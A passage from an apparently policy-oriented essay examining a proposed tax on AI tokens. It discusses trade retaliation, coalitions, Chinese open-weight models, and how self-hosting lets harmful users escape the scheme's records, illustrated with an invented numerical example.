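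The threats haven't always succeeded. Britain kept its 2 percent tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. A country's dependence on American trade seems to matter, and Canada depends on it more than almost any other country.

VAT on digital services has caused much less trouble than digital services taxes, although Trump has complained about VAT too. This is partly because a Greek company pays VAT on the same terms as an American one, whereas digital services taxes apply only above a high revenue threshold that few companies outside the United States reach. The revenue threshold that Irwin and colleagues want might make their token tax look like the taxes that the United States has punished countries for. Dropping the threshold could avoid this, but small firms would then have to do the paperwork.

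They suggest that a "coalition of the willing" adopt the tax together, because it is harder to threaten thirty countries than one. They point to the EU, which passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. That precedent is weaker for a tax, because the EU can pass such laws by a large majority, while tax laws generally need every member to agree. When the EU tried to create a common digital services tax in 2018, a handful of members, including Ireland and Sweden, blocked it, and countries such as France went ahead alone. A coalition could form outside the EU's formal procedures, but each member would have a reason to leave and attract the AI companies for itself.

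The leading open-weight models add a difficulty that no coalition of customers can solve. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, and Mozilla reports that seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, were Chinese open-weight models. The United States can tax an American host that runs one, but when a company runs one on its own server, the Chinese developer has no part in the transaction, so a treaty signed by China would make no difference.

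### Who leaves, and why it matters

Some people will escape a token tax by running models at home. This is a weak objection to the tax as a source of revenue, because some people escape every tax and governments still raise enormous sums. But it can ruin an accountability scheme if the people who escape are the ones the scheme was meant to find.

In an invented example, people in one country use AI for a million jobs a year, each worth $10, and the government charges 10 percent of that value. A tenth of the jobs go uncharged because people host the models themselves or buy from foreign sellers. Of the million jobs, 100 do serious harm, and 80 of those are among the uncharged jobs.

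| | Inside the scheme | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tax collected | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Harmful jobs | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The treasury collects 90 percent of what it would without leakage, but an investigator who relies on the scheme's records finds only 20 percent of the harm.

The lost revenue is also easier to recover than the missing records. The government can make up the revenue by raising the rate from 10 to about 11.1 percent, provided that nobody else leaves because of it. A higher rate won't bring back the 80 missing records, and it gives people another reason to leave. Better inspection may not help much with these records either. If inspectors bring in half of the hidden jobs, but these all belong to ordinary companies with servers in their accounts, revenue rises to $950,000 and the records still cover only 20 of the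 harmful jobs.

A charge meant to slow AI down falls somewhere in between. If the aim is to reduce AI use overall, a charge that misses a tenth of it is only slightly less effective. But Slesinsky was aiming at unattended loops, and a hobbyist who wants to run a loop all night has a good reason to use a home computer, where each call is free.

The calculation assumes that harm is concentrated among those who leave. If it were spread evenly, the records would cover 90 of the 100 harmful jobs. There is some evidence against the assumption. SentinelLABS notes that the leading AI companies have reported criminals and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing and break-ins, even though these companies watch for abuse and close accounts. Many wrongdoers evidently prefer a better model to a more private one. But open-weight models are now only months behind, so they give up less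 by switching than they once did. A scheme that reliably traced harmful use back to people would also give them a stronger motive to switch than a tax of a few percent would.

Much harm is also accidental. The chair company doesn't want to pay a forged invoice and has no reason to avoid a record-keeping scheme, so the records would include its mistakes. A scheme that covers only willing participants could work well for errors by honest operators and disputes between them about who should pay. It would work badly against fraudsters, so anyone who proposes such a scheme should say which of these problems it is meant to address.

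A self-hosted agent still needs a bank to move money and a supplier to order chairs. If banks and suppliers refused agents without an identifier, as Chan and his co-authors suggested in 2024, the check would happen where the agent acts, and it wouldn't matter who ran the model or whether anyone had sold tokens. An agent could still pass itself off as a person, and much fraud consists of persuading real people to make the payment themselves. But a bank can ask for identification without having to find every computer that runs a model.
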